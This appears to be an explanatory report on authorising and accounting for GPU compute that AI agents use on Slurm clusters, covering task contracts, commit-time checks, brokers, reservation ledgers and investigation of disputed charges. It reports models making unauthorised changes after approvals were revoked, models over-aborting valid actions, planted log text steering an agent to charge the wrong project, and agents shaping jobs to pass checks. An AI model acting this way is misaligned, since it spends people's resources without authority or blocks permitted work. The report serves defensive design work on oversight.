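Both methods usually decide once, when the request arrives. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes earlier work on usage control, which also covers facts that change and continues to apply during the use. Slurm already does this for amounts when it kills running jobs because their project has reached its limit. A site could also stop a job when the leader of A withdraws consent.

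The table compares how well each method can express the four facts that decide whether a use is authorised.

| | Role-based | Attribute-based | Usage control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task source | Poorly: a role belongs to an account, not to an instruction | Yes, if trusted software records where each part of the request came from | As attribute-based, and it can stop a job if the source later proves false |
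| Owner's consent | Standing consent only | Yes, with conditions and an end date | Yes, and withdrawal can end a job in progress |
| Purpose | Only with a separate role for each purpose | As a label on the request | As a label, with limits that apply during the job |
| Beneficiary | Hardly at all | As a label on the request | As a label, and it can stop the job if the recipient changes |

A label records only a claim, which may be false.

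### The running example as a policy

The researcher's task could look like this in an invented notation:

```
task: repair the failed job
set by the researcher; ends Friday at 18:00

allow    read the failed job's files in A
allow    submit tests, charged to A, up to 24 GPU-hours in total
allow    submit the rerun, charged to A, up to 40 GPU-hours in total
         script, input and settings must match the failed job;
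         memory and time limit may change

require  current consent from the university and the leader of A
require  output stays in A's folder

ask      the researcher, if a job would exceed either total
ask      the party concerned, if a required fact is missing
refuse   everything else
```

Under this policy, the system reaches the same outcomes for the reruns as the six criteria did. Because the policy fixes the project in advance, the system refuses a job charged to B whether the error came from a line in the log, a wrong default or a mistake by the model. It doesn't have to trace the source of the error, which would be much harder than fixing the project.

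The condition on the rerun also lets a machine check part of its purpose. When the researcher sets the task, the system can store a fingerprint of the script, input and settings, then compare the agent's version with it. A parameter sweep would fail this comparison, but so would a legitimate repair that needs a new setting. In that case, the agent would have to ask the researcher to change the policy.

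The tests remain loosely controlled because nobody knows beforehand what they will contain. Planted text could still get the agent to run an unrelated job in A and call it a test. The policy limits that damage to 24 GPU-hours.

### Task contracts in Agenra

*Agenra* (Shivakumar, Priya and Gao, 2026) presents a language for policies of this kind and a monitor that checks each of an agent's tool calls before it runs. In Agenra, a task contract states which actions the agent may take, on which resources, with which inputs and how many times. The application that runs the agent installs the contract before work begins, and nothing the agent reads can change it.

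Every effect has to be allowed by two lists, one of the user's permissions and one of the most the application may do. Each list has its own counters. If the researcher allows three test jobs but the university's agent software allows two, the monitor refuses the third. The stricter limit always applies, so the university doesn't have to rely on her judgement, and she can permit less than its software would allow.

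A second list of permissions helps only if it differs from the first. In the paper's main example, an agent may send the public part of a private report to a colleague, Alice, once. The sample policy copies the user's permissions into the application's list, so the second list would not catch a mistake in the first.

The same example shows a good way to handle facts that the agent discovers during the work. The user doesn't know Alice's address, so the contract leaves a blank that can be filled only by one named directory lookup, not by an address in an email. A cluster policy could similarly let the agent take the name of a free partition from the scheduler but never from a log. However, the monitor trusts the directory, so it would accept a wrong address if someone had tampered with the entry.

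Agenra can allow, deny or pause a call. It pauses a call when a rule would permit it but a requirement, such as a review, is still outstanding. It denies a call that exceeds a limit, so an agent limited to 40 GPU-hours per job would have to return to the researcher for a new contract before running a job of 46 GPU-hours. The limits count actions rather than adding up the GPU-hours used. A contract can therefore allow one job of up to 40 GPU-hours, but it would need another kind of counter to let tests of different sizes share 24 GPU-hours.

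The monitor deducts from the counters before the tool runs and does not restore the amount if the tool fails. If the connection drops just after a submission, it may be unclear whether the job went through, and restoring the amount could let the agent submit the job twice. The same rule applies when the scheduler rejects a job for a typing error, though this seems harsh.

Widening a permission in a contract can unexpectedly block a proper task and allow an improper one. Suppose an agent may delete two files, X and Y, once each, and the contract lists the permission for Y first. Someone then widens that first permission to cover either file. The monitor uses the first permission that fits, so deleting X now uses up the widened permission, and the agent can no longer delete Y. It can, however, delete X again under the original permission for X.

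Shivakumar and colleagues wrote a checker for such changes and tested it on 51 revisions of their own. It approved all 21 that kept every legitimate sequence of calls working and none of the 30 that broke one. The checker doesn't judge whether a change is wise. For example, when they raised the limit on report sends from one to two, every old sequence still worked, but the agent could now send the report twice.

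The monitor also can't enforce a rule that is missing from the policy. The report policy required the message to come from a tool that removes private fields, but it didn't restrict what the agent fed into it, so an attacker's text could pass through the tool and reach Alice. Adding one line to the policy closed the gap. Machine-checked proofs cover much of the monitor, but they only show that it follows the policy. They also assume that it handles one call at a time, so three sub-agents that submit jobs at once would have to take turns.

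### When a check is out of date

A check can be correct when it is made but out of date by the time the job runs. Suppose the agent submits the rerun at 5 p.m., when everyone has consented, and the job waits in the queue until 2 a.m. The leader of A withdraws consent at 8 p.m. If the system checked only at submission, it runs the job without the leader's consent.

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) calls for the system to check authorisation at the moment of commitment, the last point at which it can still withhold the effect. The check and the effect must be a single step, so that nothing can change between them. For GPU-hours, that point is when the job starts, because a queued job has not used any.

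The paper lists five kinds of evidence that the system needs at that moment. The table applies them to the queued rerun.

| Evidence | What has to hold | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | A live approval covers this exact effect | The researcher's approval of the rerun still stands |
| Premises | The facts behind the approval have not changed | The failed job's input files are the same ones |
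| Dependencies | Earlier steps have finished | The agent has completed its diagnosis |
| Binding | The request matches what someone approved | The script, project and GPU-hours are the same |
| Eligibility | Nobody has cancelled this line of work | The sub-agent that submitted the job is still on the task |

All five have to belong to the same approval. In one of Santos-Grueiro's examples, an approval to change version 7 of a support ticket is still live, but the ticket is now at version 8, and the approval to change version 8 has been revoked. A system that checks separately for a live approval and for an approval of the current version will find both, even though no live approval covers version 8.

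In one paper's deterministic test of 12 authorised and 12 unauthorised cases, checking the resource again shortly before the change still let through nine unauthorised cases. Some used forged or incomplete evidence, and in others the approval disappeared after the last check. Services that verified all the evidence in the same step as the change refused all 12 unauthorised cases and completed all 12 authorised ones. The results were the same with and without the paper's monitor, CommitGate, so a site could build the check into its scheduler.

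Approvals can also fail for reasons other than delay. The paper examines 17 published security notices from three agent products in which an approval did not cover what the product did. In five, something changed after the approval, such as the contents of an approved script. In the other 12, nothing changed, but the product did something the person had not approved, for instance by running a command with arguments that the approval screen had hidden. Thirteen of the 17 notices concern one product, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

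Telling an agent that an approval or condition has changed helps, if the message arrives in time. Santos-Grueiro gave five models 18 tasks with instructions to make a change only while its approval and conditions still held, then altered the approval or a condition partway through. Each model had 36 runs in each setup. Without any signal, GPT-5.6 Sol made an unauthorised change in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, though in 22 of the 36 their tools could not have revealed what had happened. When the service sent a notice, the figures fell to one and zero. When the agent instead had a tool for looking up the current status, GPT-5.6 Sol used it after the alteration in 34 runs and made two unauthorised changes, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 used it in only 12 and made 22.

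An agent may not check whether a use is authorised, even when it could, and authorisation can end after it checks. The service that makes the change should therefore do the final check.

A refusal at that point need not end the work. In a coding study, Santos-Grueiro silently revoked permission to publish to the live version of a program. In 11 of 12 runs with three of the models, the agent met a refusal and then published to a separately approved test version, as its instructions allowed. In the remaining run, the agent stopped.

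Putting the check and the effect in one step is harder when different parties keep the records. If A's leader manages consent in one system and Slurm starts jobs in another, neither system can freeze the other's records between the check and the start of the job. The paper proposes a single-use permit for the exact job, which expires after a short time. Slurm would accept the permit even if the leader withdrew consent just after it was issued, so the permit's lifetime limits how long a withdrawn consent can still have effect. A permit that lasted through a nine-hour queue could let a job start hours after consent was withdrawn, so the site should issue it just before the job starts.

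### When the agent acquires something new

An agent may also acquire resources that were not known in advance, by renting a cloud machine, opening an account or starting another agent. Nobody has examined what these resources would let the agent do. Zhu and Wang argue that permission to acquire a resource should not count as permission to use it.

In the paper's main case, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated machine with read-only access. The order is valid, the price is correct and the provider delivers the machine. But the machine comes with an administrator's credential and can reach outside networks. A system that checks only the order, payment and receipt can't detect this, because a safe machine could produce the same records.

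Their design puts a broker, a program outside the agent's control, between the agent and the provider. The purchase then takes six steps:

1. *Propose.* The agent asks for the machine. The broker checks the provider, the stated purpose and the source of the money against the task, and records exactly what the agent requested.
2. *Reserve.* The $20 is set aside, so that the agent can't promise the same money elsewhere.
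3. *Dispatch.* The broker places the order under a fixed reference number. If the connection fails, it repeats the same order and doesn't create a new one.
4. *Quarantine.* The machine's credential goes to the broker, and the agent can't use it yet.
5. *Resolve.* The broker finds out from the provider's own records what the machine can do. If an important fact is missing, it assumes the widest power the machine could have, or leaves the machine in quarantine if it can't establish a limit.
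6. *Activate.* The broker compares those actual powers with the task and with everything else the agent holds. Only if they fit does the agent receive a reference through which it can use the machine.

The first five steps succeed in the $20 case. The sixth fails because the task allowed only read access, and the agent never receives the administrator's credential. Someone still has to cancel or delete the machine, which may keep costing money while it is quarantined.

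Even after activation, each protected use needs its own single-use permit, and the broker checks again when the use takes effect, much as Santos-Grueiro proposes.

Checking everything the agent holds catches problems that a spending limit misses. In another of Zhu and Wang's cases, four free workers enrol under four names although the task allows only one. No budget would stop them because they cost nothing. A refund doesn't disable a credential either, so the broker keeps counting the credential until it has proof that nobody can use it.

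Cloud providers already offer part of this protection. Amazon's cloud service, for example, separates permission to start a machine from permission to give it a particular role. A careful administrator could probably have prevented the $20 case with that control alone. The broker's advantage is that it applies one rule across providers and other kinds of resource.

Zhu and Wang tested a reference version of the design on 60 traces, or recorded sequences of events. It accepted all 20 benign traces and rejected all 40 unsafe ones: 25 at activation, five at delivery and ten when the agent tried to use the resource. A separately written checker reached the same result on every trace.

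These scores show that the program follows its specification. The authors wrote the traces and fixed the correct answers beforehand. The 40 unsafe traces are eight kinds of failure repeated for five kinds of resource, so they give little evidence of how the program would handle a ninth kind. The traces involved no real providers or working credentials. A further test started real containers on one computer. Both benign cases finished and none of the 16 unsafe cases caused an unauthorised start, but a fixed script chose the actions rather than a language model.

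The design also has proofs that hold for every sequence of events in the model, under 11 assumptions. The first is that every relevant action passes through the broker. In the tested setup, that assumption doesn't cover general shell commands or direct network access, but agents on a cluster mostly work through the shell. To get the guarantee, a site would have to run the agent where it can't reach the researcher's saved login or contact a cloud provider by itself. Otherwise the agent could order the machine without going through the broker.

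### What resists encoding

Zhu and Wang's requests include fields for purpose and beneficiary, so the broker can compare both with the task. In the container test, the broker could inspect a container to find its memory limit and whether it had network access, but not what the work was for or who would benefit. Those values came from a profile that Zhu and Wang had registered in advance.

On a cluster, too, a system can only check signs of a job's purpose, such as whether a rerun matches the failed job or uses ten times the resources of earlier jobs. Each sign has exceptions, and an agent that learned the checks could shape its jobs to pass them.

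Checking who benefits is harder still. The policy above keeps the output in A's folder, which stops the agent from sending results straight to a company, but a collaborator could still copy them the next day. If he added the company's extra table to the settings before the original job failed, the fingerprint includes the table and the rerun passes. The deal between him and the company may exist only in a conversation, so the system may have no record of it to check.

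A database can record consent, but even if the system checks it at the moment of use, the result will be wrong if someone has withdrawn consent and nobody has entered the withdrawal.

The policy is still useful despite these gaps, because the system can hold the agent to the purpose and recipients that the researcher stated in advance. Her statement may be wrong or incomplete, but someone can review it once for the whole task.

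### Rules, models and people

A site can check each use against fixed rules, ask a language model to judge it, or ask a person. Zhou and Zhang describe systems of each kind, including some that derive rules from the task and others that predict what the user would choose.

Fixed rules are fast and produce the same result each time. CommitGate added less than a millisecond on average to operations that took about 50 milliseconds, and Zhu and Wang's checks took about two milliseconds per trace, excluding storage and network delays. Errors come from the people who write the rules, who may omit a line and let something through, as in the report policy, or write a line so crude that it blocks harmless work. In one of Santos-Grueiro's tests, an approval became invalid whenever any part of a record changed, so the system refused changes even when the altered field was irrelevant to them.

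Rules also need maintenance. In *The Agent Access Model*, Matt Silverlock of Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, suggests reviewing them against logs of what agents did. A permission that no agent uses may be unnecessary, and repeated refusals may mean a rule is too strict. But an attacker can repeat a forbidden request until it looks routine, and a rarely used permission may exist for emergencies. Silverlock therefore proposes that a person decide on each change and that it apply only to later tasks.

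A language model can assess things that a rule can't, such as whether ten runs are a sensible way to find an unstable setting, but it usually takes seconds and its errors are harder to predict. Santos-Grueiro gave models a pending action and the result of a validity check, and asked them to commit or abort. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, committed 207 of the 215 actions that the check had flagged as invalid. Claude Sonnet 5.5 committed none, but aborted 32 of the 54 valid actions. GPT-5.6 Sol committed four of the invalid actions and aborted all 54 valid ones on the grounds that another check was needed, which the test didn't allow.

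GPT-5.6 Sol might have asked instead if the test had allowed it, so it would probably be less obstructive in practice than it was in the test. Still, if 98 of 100 jobs were fine, a reviewer with Claude Sonnet 5.5's record would delay about 58 of them.

A model that reviews an agent may read the same planted text as the agent. Because an attacker can influence a model's guess about intent, Silverlock accepts that guess as one input to a decision but doesn't let it set the limits on what the agent may do. The proposal contrasts this with Google's *Beyond Zero*, which uses a reasoning engine for each access decision. It suggests combining the two by applying fixed limits first, then having a model judge only what falls within them.

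Even if a model judged an action's relevance perfectly, that would not establish whether the action was authorised. Zhou and Zhang point out about one system that whether an action contributes to the task is separate from whether anyone has authorised it.

The main reason to ask a person is that neither rules nor a model can supply missing consent. The answer may take a minute or a weekend. If requests are frequent, people may also stop reading what they approve, a risk Arizona's rule also carries. Silverlock warns of this too but gives no measurements.

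A careful approval can also be out of date by the time the software acts on it. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, can pause an agent until a person approves its next action. Santos-Grueiro ran it with scripted approvers and changed a relevant fact before the approved action took place. All 28 actions went ahead without valid authority, through no fault of the approver, because the toolkit didn't check again when it resumed. Added checks blocked all 28 in matching runs.

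The three methods work best in a fixed order. Rules should settle the project, the totals and the recipients, because software can check those exactly. A model can then review jobs that the rules allow, such as the tests, and refer doubtful ones to the researcher. It should not be able to approve a job the rules refuse, so its mistakes can cause delay but can't widen the agent's authority. People then answer only the questions that the rules or the model refer to them.

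Each request for approval should show the exact job, and the answer should cover only that job. Suppose the agent asks at midnight for 46 GPU-hours in A, and the researcher approves at 8 a.m. If the agent has changed the script in the meantime, the system should apply her approval only to the old script and ask her again.

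## How to account for the compute an agent uses

When the system lets a job start, it has only an estimate of the compute the job will need. Afterwards, someone has to find out how much it used, charge the right project and, if anybody objects, work out whether the use was authorised. How well they can do this depends on what the usage record contains.

### What a usage record must hold

A reviewer needs six facts to judge whether a past use of compute was authorised. SchedMD's manual page for *sacct*, the command that displays Slurm's job records, lists more than a hundred fields, but they cover only some of these facts.

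| Fact | What Slurm records | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Amount | The resources the job held, and for how long | Model calls and anything else outside the cluster |
| Account charged | The project account | Who chose it, and why |
| Principal | The user's login | Whether that user asked for the job |
| Agent and sub-agent | Nothing specific | Which of them submitted the job |
| Task | A job name, and a comment if the site stores comments | The request and its limits |
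| Recipient of the output | The path of the output file | Who read or copied the file |

Slurm stores some useful evidence, including a job's script, environment settings and comment, only if the site has switched this on. A site can also turn off job records entirely, according to ManKier's *slurm.conf*, a copy of the manual page for Slurm's configuration file.

The software that runs the agent has to supply the missing facts. It could give each task a number, write that number in a field of the job record, and store the request, the limits and the sub-agent's name under the same number somewhere the agent can't edit. Slurm has a suitable field, the workload characterisation key, which is a free-form label for grouping jobs from different accounts. A site can restrict which keys each user may use, so an agent can't invent one. However, according to SchedMD, a management command can later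 change the key, the comment and even the recorded resources, so the key should only point to the task record.

### Charging the activity instead of the process

An agent that works for several people makes compute harder to account for, because one running program may do work that should be counted against different projects. Web servers had this problem in the 1990s. *Resource containers* (Banga, Druschel and Mogul, 1999) pointed out that operating systems used the process (a running program) both as the unit they isolated from other programs and as the unit to which they attributed processor time and memory. A web server might handle hundreds of connections in one process, so the operating system couldn't measure how much each connection used. It also miscounted work that it did on the server's behalf, such as handling network traffic.

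One solution is the resource container, a separate record of everything that one activity uses. A thread is a strand of work within a process, and the system charges its use to the container it is currently bound to. When a thread switches to another connection, the server binds it to that connection's container. A new thread starts with the container of the thread that created it. A process can also pass a container to another process, so that work done there for the same activity is charged to the same container.

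Containers can also sit inside other containers, and a parent's limit covers all its children together. Banga and colleagues tested this on a server that started separate programs to build some pages on demand. With four such requests running, the main server got only 40% of the processor, and its output of ordinary pages fell to 44% of the maximum. When the researchers put the extra programs under a parent container with a limit of 30% or 10% of the processor, the system enforced the limit almost exactly. Creating a new container for every request did not noticeably affect the server's speed.

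This design suits an agent that serves several parties. Suppose one agent repairs a researcher's job in project A and answers questions for her colleague in project C. If the university charges the researcher because she started the agent, she also pays for her colleague's model calls. With this design, the agent's software would open a container for each task, and any sub-agent would inherit the container of the task it works on. The university could then charge each project for its own tasks.

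The original design lets a program change its own container binding at any time, and Banga and colleagues don't address who may use which container. That was reasonable for a web server that its owner had written. With an agent, however, an attacker could use planted text to control which container is charged. Software outside the language model should therefore set the container when the task begins. A thread also charges only one container at a time, so the design doesn't divide the compute used for work that helps two projects at once, such as reading a manual that both need.

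### How Slurm counts and limits use

Slurm charges each job to an association of cluster, project account and user. A site can give each resource a billing weight to reflect its value. If a processor counts as 1 unit an hour and a GPU as 20, a job with four GPUs and 16 processors is charged a total of 96 units an hour. The site can also apply a usage factor to a class of jobs. With a factor of 0.5, the same job is charged 48 units an hour, and with a factor of 0 it adds nothing to the project's usage. A reviewer may therefore learn little from a project's bill about how many GPU-hours an agent used, and she should compare her limit with the GPUs and hours in the job record.

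An agent that writes its own scripts can avoid some of these rules by accident. SchedMD explains that if a site limits users to one GPU of a particular model, and a job requests two GPUs without specifying a model, Slurm doesn't apply the limit and may supply two of the restricted kind. Billing weights can have the same problem, so the site has to either set a weight for GPUs requested without a model as well, or require every job to specify one.

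Slurm can cap a project account's total GPU-minutes. By default, the recorded total can shrink over time because Slurm gradually discounts old use when it sets priorities. If the half-life is two weeks, 400 GPU-hours count as 200 after two weeks. A site that grants a fixed number of hours has to switch off this discounting, or the project will get more than its allocation. A second group limit caps the GPU time that running jobs may still use, based on their time limits. It prevents a group from committing too much at once but doesn't count finished jobs, so three jobs of 20 GPU-hours each could run one after another under a limit of 40 GPU-hours.

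Project accounts can have sub-accounts. A site can make the leader of A a coordinator, who may create sub-accounts and change their limits. The leader could then create one for the repair with a cap of 2,400 GPU-minutes, which would give Slurm a record of the researcher's 40 GPU-hours. The sub-account would also make it easier to withdraw consent. If the leader deletes its associations, Slurm immediately cancels all their running and waiting jobs, whereas lowering a limit doesn't cancel running jobs. But setting up sub-accounts takes effort for each task, and a sub-account doesn't stop an agent with the researcher's full login from charging A itself or B.

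### Reserving compute before a job starts

A limit can fail when several jobs start at once. Suppose the failed job consists of three independent parts, and the agent gives each part to a sub-agent to rerun. Each sub-agent requests four GPUs for five hours, or 20 GPU-hours. If the system compares each request separately with the limit of 40 GPU-hours, it approves all three, and together they use 60 GPU-hours.

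To prevent this, the system has to set aside the full amount of each request before the job starts. What remains is

free = limit − spent − reserved

When a job ends, the system settles the reservation by moving what the job used to "spent" and freeing the rest. The ledger for the three parts would look like this, in GPU-hours:

| Event | Spent | Reserved | Free |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researcher sets the limit | 0 | 0 | 40 |
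| Part 1 requests 20, and the system accepts | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| Part 2 requests 20, and the system accepts | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Part 3 requests 20, and the system refuses | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| Part 1 ends after two hours | 8 | 20 | 12 |
| Part 3 requests 12, and the system accepts | 8 | 32 | 0 |

Part 1 held four GPUs for two hours, so it used 8 GPU-hours and the other 12 in its reservation became free. Part 2 may also have been running for two hours, but its whole reservation of 20 GPU-hours stays in place because Part 2 may still need all of it. Part 3 can therefore run on four GPUs for at most three hours. If it can't finish in that time, its sub-agent should wait to see how many GPU-hours Part 2 leaves unused, or the agent should ask the researcher for more.

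The check and the reservation have to be one step. Otherwise all three sub-agents can read a balance of 40 before any of them reduces it. Khan (2026), in *Token Budgets*, reproduced this fault with several sub-agents sharing a spending cap. They exceeded the cap in all 30 runs without a lock on the balance, but never did with a lock or either of two other ways of controlling access. Khan also built a budget in Rust that makes the faulty version fail to compile, so a programmer can't forget the lock. An ordinary lock kept to the cap just as well when the programmer remembered to use it.

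Another method is to split the budget. In *Concordat* (2026), a system for coordinating agents, an agent that hands work to another also transfers part of its own allowance. The sub-agents then don't need to check a shared balance. But an even split of the 40 GPU-hours would give each sub-agent about 13.3, so none could run a job that needs 20, even if another needed only 8. A split also depends on correct arithmetic. An early version of *Concordat* accepted negative amounts, so an agent with 40 GPU-hours could transfer −20 and have 60 left. The developers fixed this in the next version.

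Reservations depend on accurate estimates. Khan's default method reserved four to six times what model calls actually cost, which protects the budget but blocks work that would have fitted within it. Agents, by contrast, tend to underestimate their own needs. *BAGEN* (2026), a study of whether agents can predict their spending, found that single-number estimates were systematically too low and changed between the first turn and later ones. It proposes that agents give a range and update it as they work. On a cluster, a job with too short a time limit stops before it finishes and may waste all the compute it has used, so the run time of a similar earlier job is probably a better guide than the agent's guess.

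Agenra never restores a deducted amount, because a dropped connection can leave it unclear whether the work happened. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) describes a system for running long-lived agents that does release a reservation, but only with proof that the work never started. If the work may have started and nobody can measure it, the system counts the full reserved amount.

### Runaway spending

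Overruns already cost users money. Khan collected 63 confirmed cases from the public issue trackers of agent software between 2023 and 2026. One user reported about $2,150 of unintended spending, and another spent $235 in four days. Khan also gathered 47 related entries, mostly requests for budget controls or developers' admissions that their software lacked them. Of the 110 entries, the largest group, 27, concerns agents that keep retrying something that fails, and 11 concern work handed to several agents at once.

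These figures don't measure how common overruns are. Khan chose projects partly because they had reported such problems, and two people who sorted the entries by cause agreed only moderately. Khan also found no case in which someone stopped an overrun before any user paid for it, but people rarely file bug reports about losses that were prevented.

Limiting the number of steps doesn't control cost, because one step may use far more compute than another. In one test, agents with step limits spent up to almost 14 times the spending cap, though the cap was only about half a cent. Tools that added up the cost after each call did better but still let through the call that exceeded the cap. Khan's own budget blocked that call before it was sent.

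Models that reason at length before answering may exceed even a reservation, because providers charge for hidden reasoning that the usual output limit doesn't cover. A site that pays for these calls should also set a limit with the provider.

### Shared, idle and failed jobs

Slurm charges each job to one project account, so it can't split a job's GPU-hours between two projects that both need it. Suppose project A needs a simulation that takes 38 GPU-hours and project B needs a related one that takes 20. A combined job would produce both sets of results in 44 GPU-hours, 14 fewer than two separate jobs.

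Adding B's results to A's job takes 6 more GPU-hours, and adding A's results to B's job takes 24 more. If B is charged less than 6 GPU-hours, A is covering part of the compute for B's research. If B is charged more than 20, it would use fewer GPU-hours by running its own job. By the same reasoning, A should be charged between 24 and 38.

| Way of dividing 44 GPU-hours | A pays | B pays | Is it fair to both? |
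|---|---|---|---|
| Equally | 22 | 22 | No: B pays more than its own job would cost |
| B pays only for what it adds | 38 | 6 | Acceptable, but B gets the whole saving |
| In proportion to the cost of separate jobs | 28.8 | 15.2 | Yes: both save about a quarter |

The two leaders should choose the method before the job runs, and decide whether the same shares apply if it fails. The agent can propose a split but can't choose one. The university also has to agree to the method, because its rule against moving hours between projects might seem to forbid the adjustment. There is a good argument that it doesn't, since B's hours would be used for B's own results.

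Some sites arrange in advance for jobs to use capacity that another group paid for. At the University of Florida, groups buy capacity on the cluster, and a low-priority class of jobs can borrow what other groups aren't using, as UF Research Computing's *Account and QOS limits under SLURM* explains. Slurm records each job's class, which helps a reviewer distinguish permitted borrowing from a job charged to the wrong group.

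Idle time should normally count as use. An agent that holds four GPUs for three hours while it waits for the researcher's answer has used 12 GPU-hours, because nobody else could use those GPUs. Slurm likewise calculates processor time by multiplying the number of processors a job holds by the elapsed time. It separately records how long the processors were busy, and a large gap between the two figures suggests waste. If someone cancelled the job, though, the second figure may omit processor time used by programs the job had started, so a busy job can look idle.

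For a failed job, the cause should decide who pays. Slurm's labels are a useful start:

| How the job ended | Slurm's label | Who should usually pay |
|---|---|---|
| A machine broke | NODE_FAIL | The site, through a refund |
| The job used too much memory | OUT_OF_MEMORY | The project |
| The job reached its time limit | TIMEOUT | The project |
| Someone cancelled it | CANCELLED | The project, unless the site cancelled it for its own reasons |
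| The scheduler removed it to make room | PREEMPTED | Whoever the site's terms name |

The label on a failed job doesn't always identify the cause. A job may run out of memory because of a fault in software that the site installed, and the project's leader could then reasonably ask for the compute hours back.

A refund should appear as a new entry beside the original charge, so that a later reviewer can see both. The refunded hours should be added back to the researcher's limit only after the site confirms the refund. If a machine breaks after the agent has used 6 of its 40 GPU-hours, the agent has 34 left until that confirmation. If it counted the 6 hours as returned before then, it might spend hours that the site later declines to refund.

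### When two records disagree

Two parties can both keep accurate records and still report different amounts. Suppose a machine breaks one hour into the researcher's rerun. Slurm puts the job back in the queue under the same number, and it then runs for 9.5 hours and finishes. With four GPUs, the two runs use 4 and 38 GPU-hours. The leader of A sees that the project has lost 42 GPU-hours. The researcher looks up the job and sees only 38, because Slurm's command shows just the latest run unless she asks for duplicate records.

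Slurm also gives every run its own identifier, and a job that returns to the queue gets a new one. She and the leader can use these identifiers to match their records run by run and find the missing 4 GPU-hours, which the site should refund.

Model calls are harder to reconcile because the provider holds the billing records. Khan cites public reports of missing usage data from providers, and a call that the user cancels may end without a final usage count. Counts kept by software on the user's side can be wrong too. Zhang warns that the counters in Agent libOS don't show the exact number of requests, what the provider billed or how much money was spent, partly because one recorded call may include several attempts.

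The parties should agree beforehand which record they will use to settle disputes about each resource. The scheduler's record is the natural choice for GPU time and the provider's for model calls, but the parties should have a right to challenge errors in either. The agent's own count can help find discrepancies, but it shouldn't be used alone to resolve them, since an agent may be able to change it.

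### Why a budget doesn't settle authorisation

Zhang writes that a budget "does not authorize the operation it measures". An agent that charges 38 GPU-hours of A's work to B stays under the limit of 40, and so does the unrequested parameter sweep that follows a short repair. Both uses are unauthorised, but a reviewer who looks only at the total would miss them. Staying within budget also doesn't show that the work was useful to the person who asked for it.

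An apparent overrun needs the same care, because checking it may show that the agent stayed within its limit. In the disagreement above, the records show 42 GPU-hours against a limit of 40, but 4 of those came from a broken machine, and without them the total is 38. The researcher may also have approved a higher limit in a message that nobody copied to the ledger.

Some overruns are real but involve no misuse. If three sub-agents use 60 GPU-hours because the system checked their requests separately, the last 20 are unauthorised, since the researcher allowed only 40. But nobody intended the overrun, and each sub-agent followed the answer the system gave it. The site should repair the check, and the researcher and A's leader have to decide with the site who pays. An overrun is stronger evidence of misuse if someone split a large job to avoid a limit, ignored a refusal or changed the records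 afterwards.

### Rebuilding a disputed use

Suppose the leader of B finds a charge of 38 GPU-hours for a job she doesn't recognise. An investigator should first save copies of the relevant records, because logs may expire and the agent may still be able to edit its own files. The next step is to retrieve every run of the job from Slurm, including duplicates, and put all the evidence in order of time:

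| Time | Event | Where the evidence is | Who might have changed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17:02 | The researcher asks for a rerun in A, with a limit of 40 | The task record | Whoever runs the agent's software |
| 17:20 | The log-reading sub-agent opens a log that contains an instruction to use B | The agent's log and the file itself | Possibly the agent, and anyone who can edit the file |
| 17:31 | The rerunning sub-agent submits a job that names B | The agent's log and Slurm's copy of the command | Possibly the agent, for its own log; an administrator, for Slurm's |
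| 02:00 | The job starts on four GPUs | Slurm | An administrator |
| 11:30 | The job finishes, after using 38 GPU-hours | Slurm | An administrator |

The submission helps to explain the charge. Slurm records the full command that submitted the job, and some sites also keep the script, as Purdue RCAC routinely does. If the command or script names B, the investigator has to find out where that choice came from. If neither names an account and the researcher's default is B, the omission probably caused the charge, though an environment setting could also have selected B. If they name A but the record shows B, someone may have reassigned the job later, and the agent might have done nothing wrong. Slurm lets coordinators reassign jobs within their area.

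Here the command names B, so the investigator checks the agent's log. The Slurm job number should match the one the rerunning sub-agent received when it submitted the job. The sub-agent's instructions should show whether B came from the main agent, and the main agent's inputs should show whether B came from the log reader. Li recommends connecting related actions across agents, because a problem spread across several agents can look like unrelated, ordinary events.

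The investigator then compares the job with the rules and consents that applied at 17:31, when the sub-agent submitted it, and at 02:00, when the job started using GPUs. This includes checking who belonged to B at those times, because someone may have joined or left since. The output folder and any later copies may show who benefited from the job.

The report should separate what the records establish from what the investigator infers. Slurm's record establishes how much compute the job used, which account was charged and which login submitted it. If the agent's log matches that record, the investigator can be fairly confident which sub-agent submitted the job, but can only infer that the line in the log caused the choice of B. Without the agent's log, the investigator could still establish that A's work was charged to B by comparing the job's script and input with those of the failed job,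 but probably couldn't establish why.

In either case, the university can correct the charge by crediting 38 GPU-hours to B and charging them to A, where the researcher had asked for the job to run. It keeps the original entry. The rerun then counts towards her limit, which leaves the agent 2 GPU-hours for the rest of the task.
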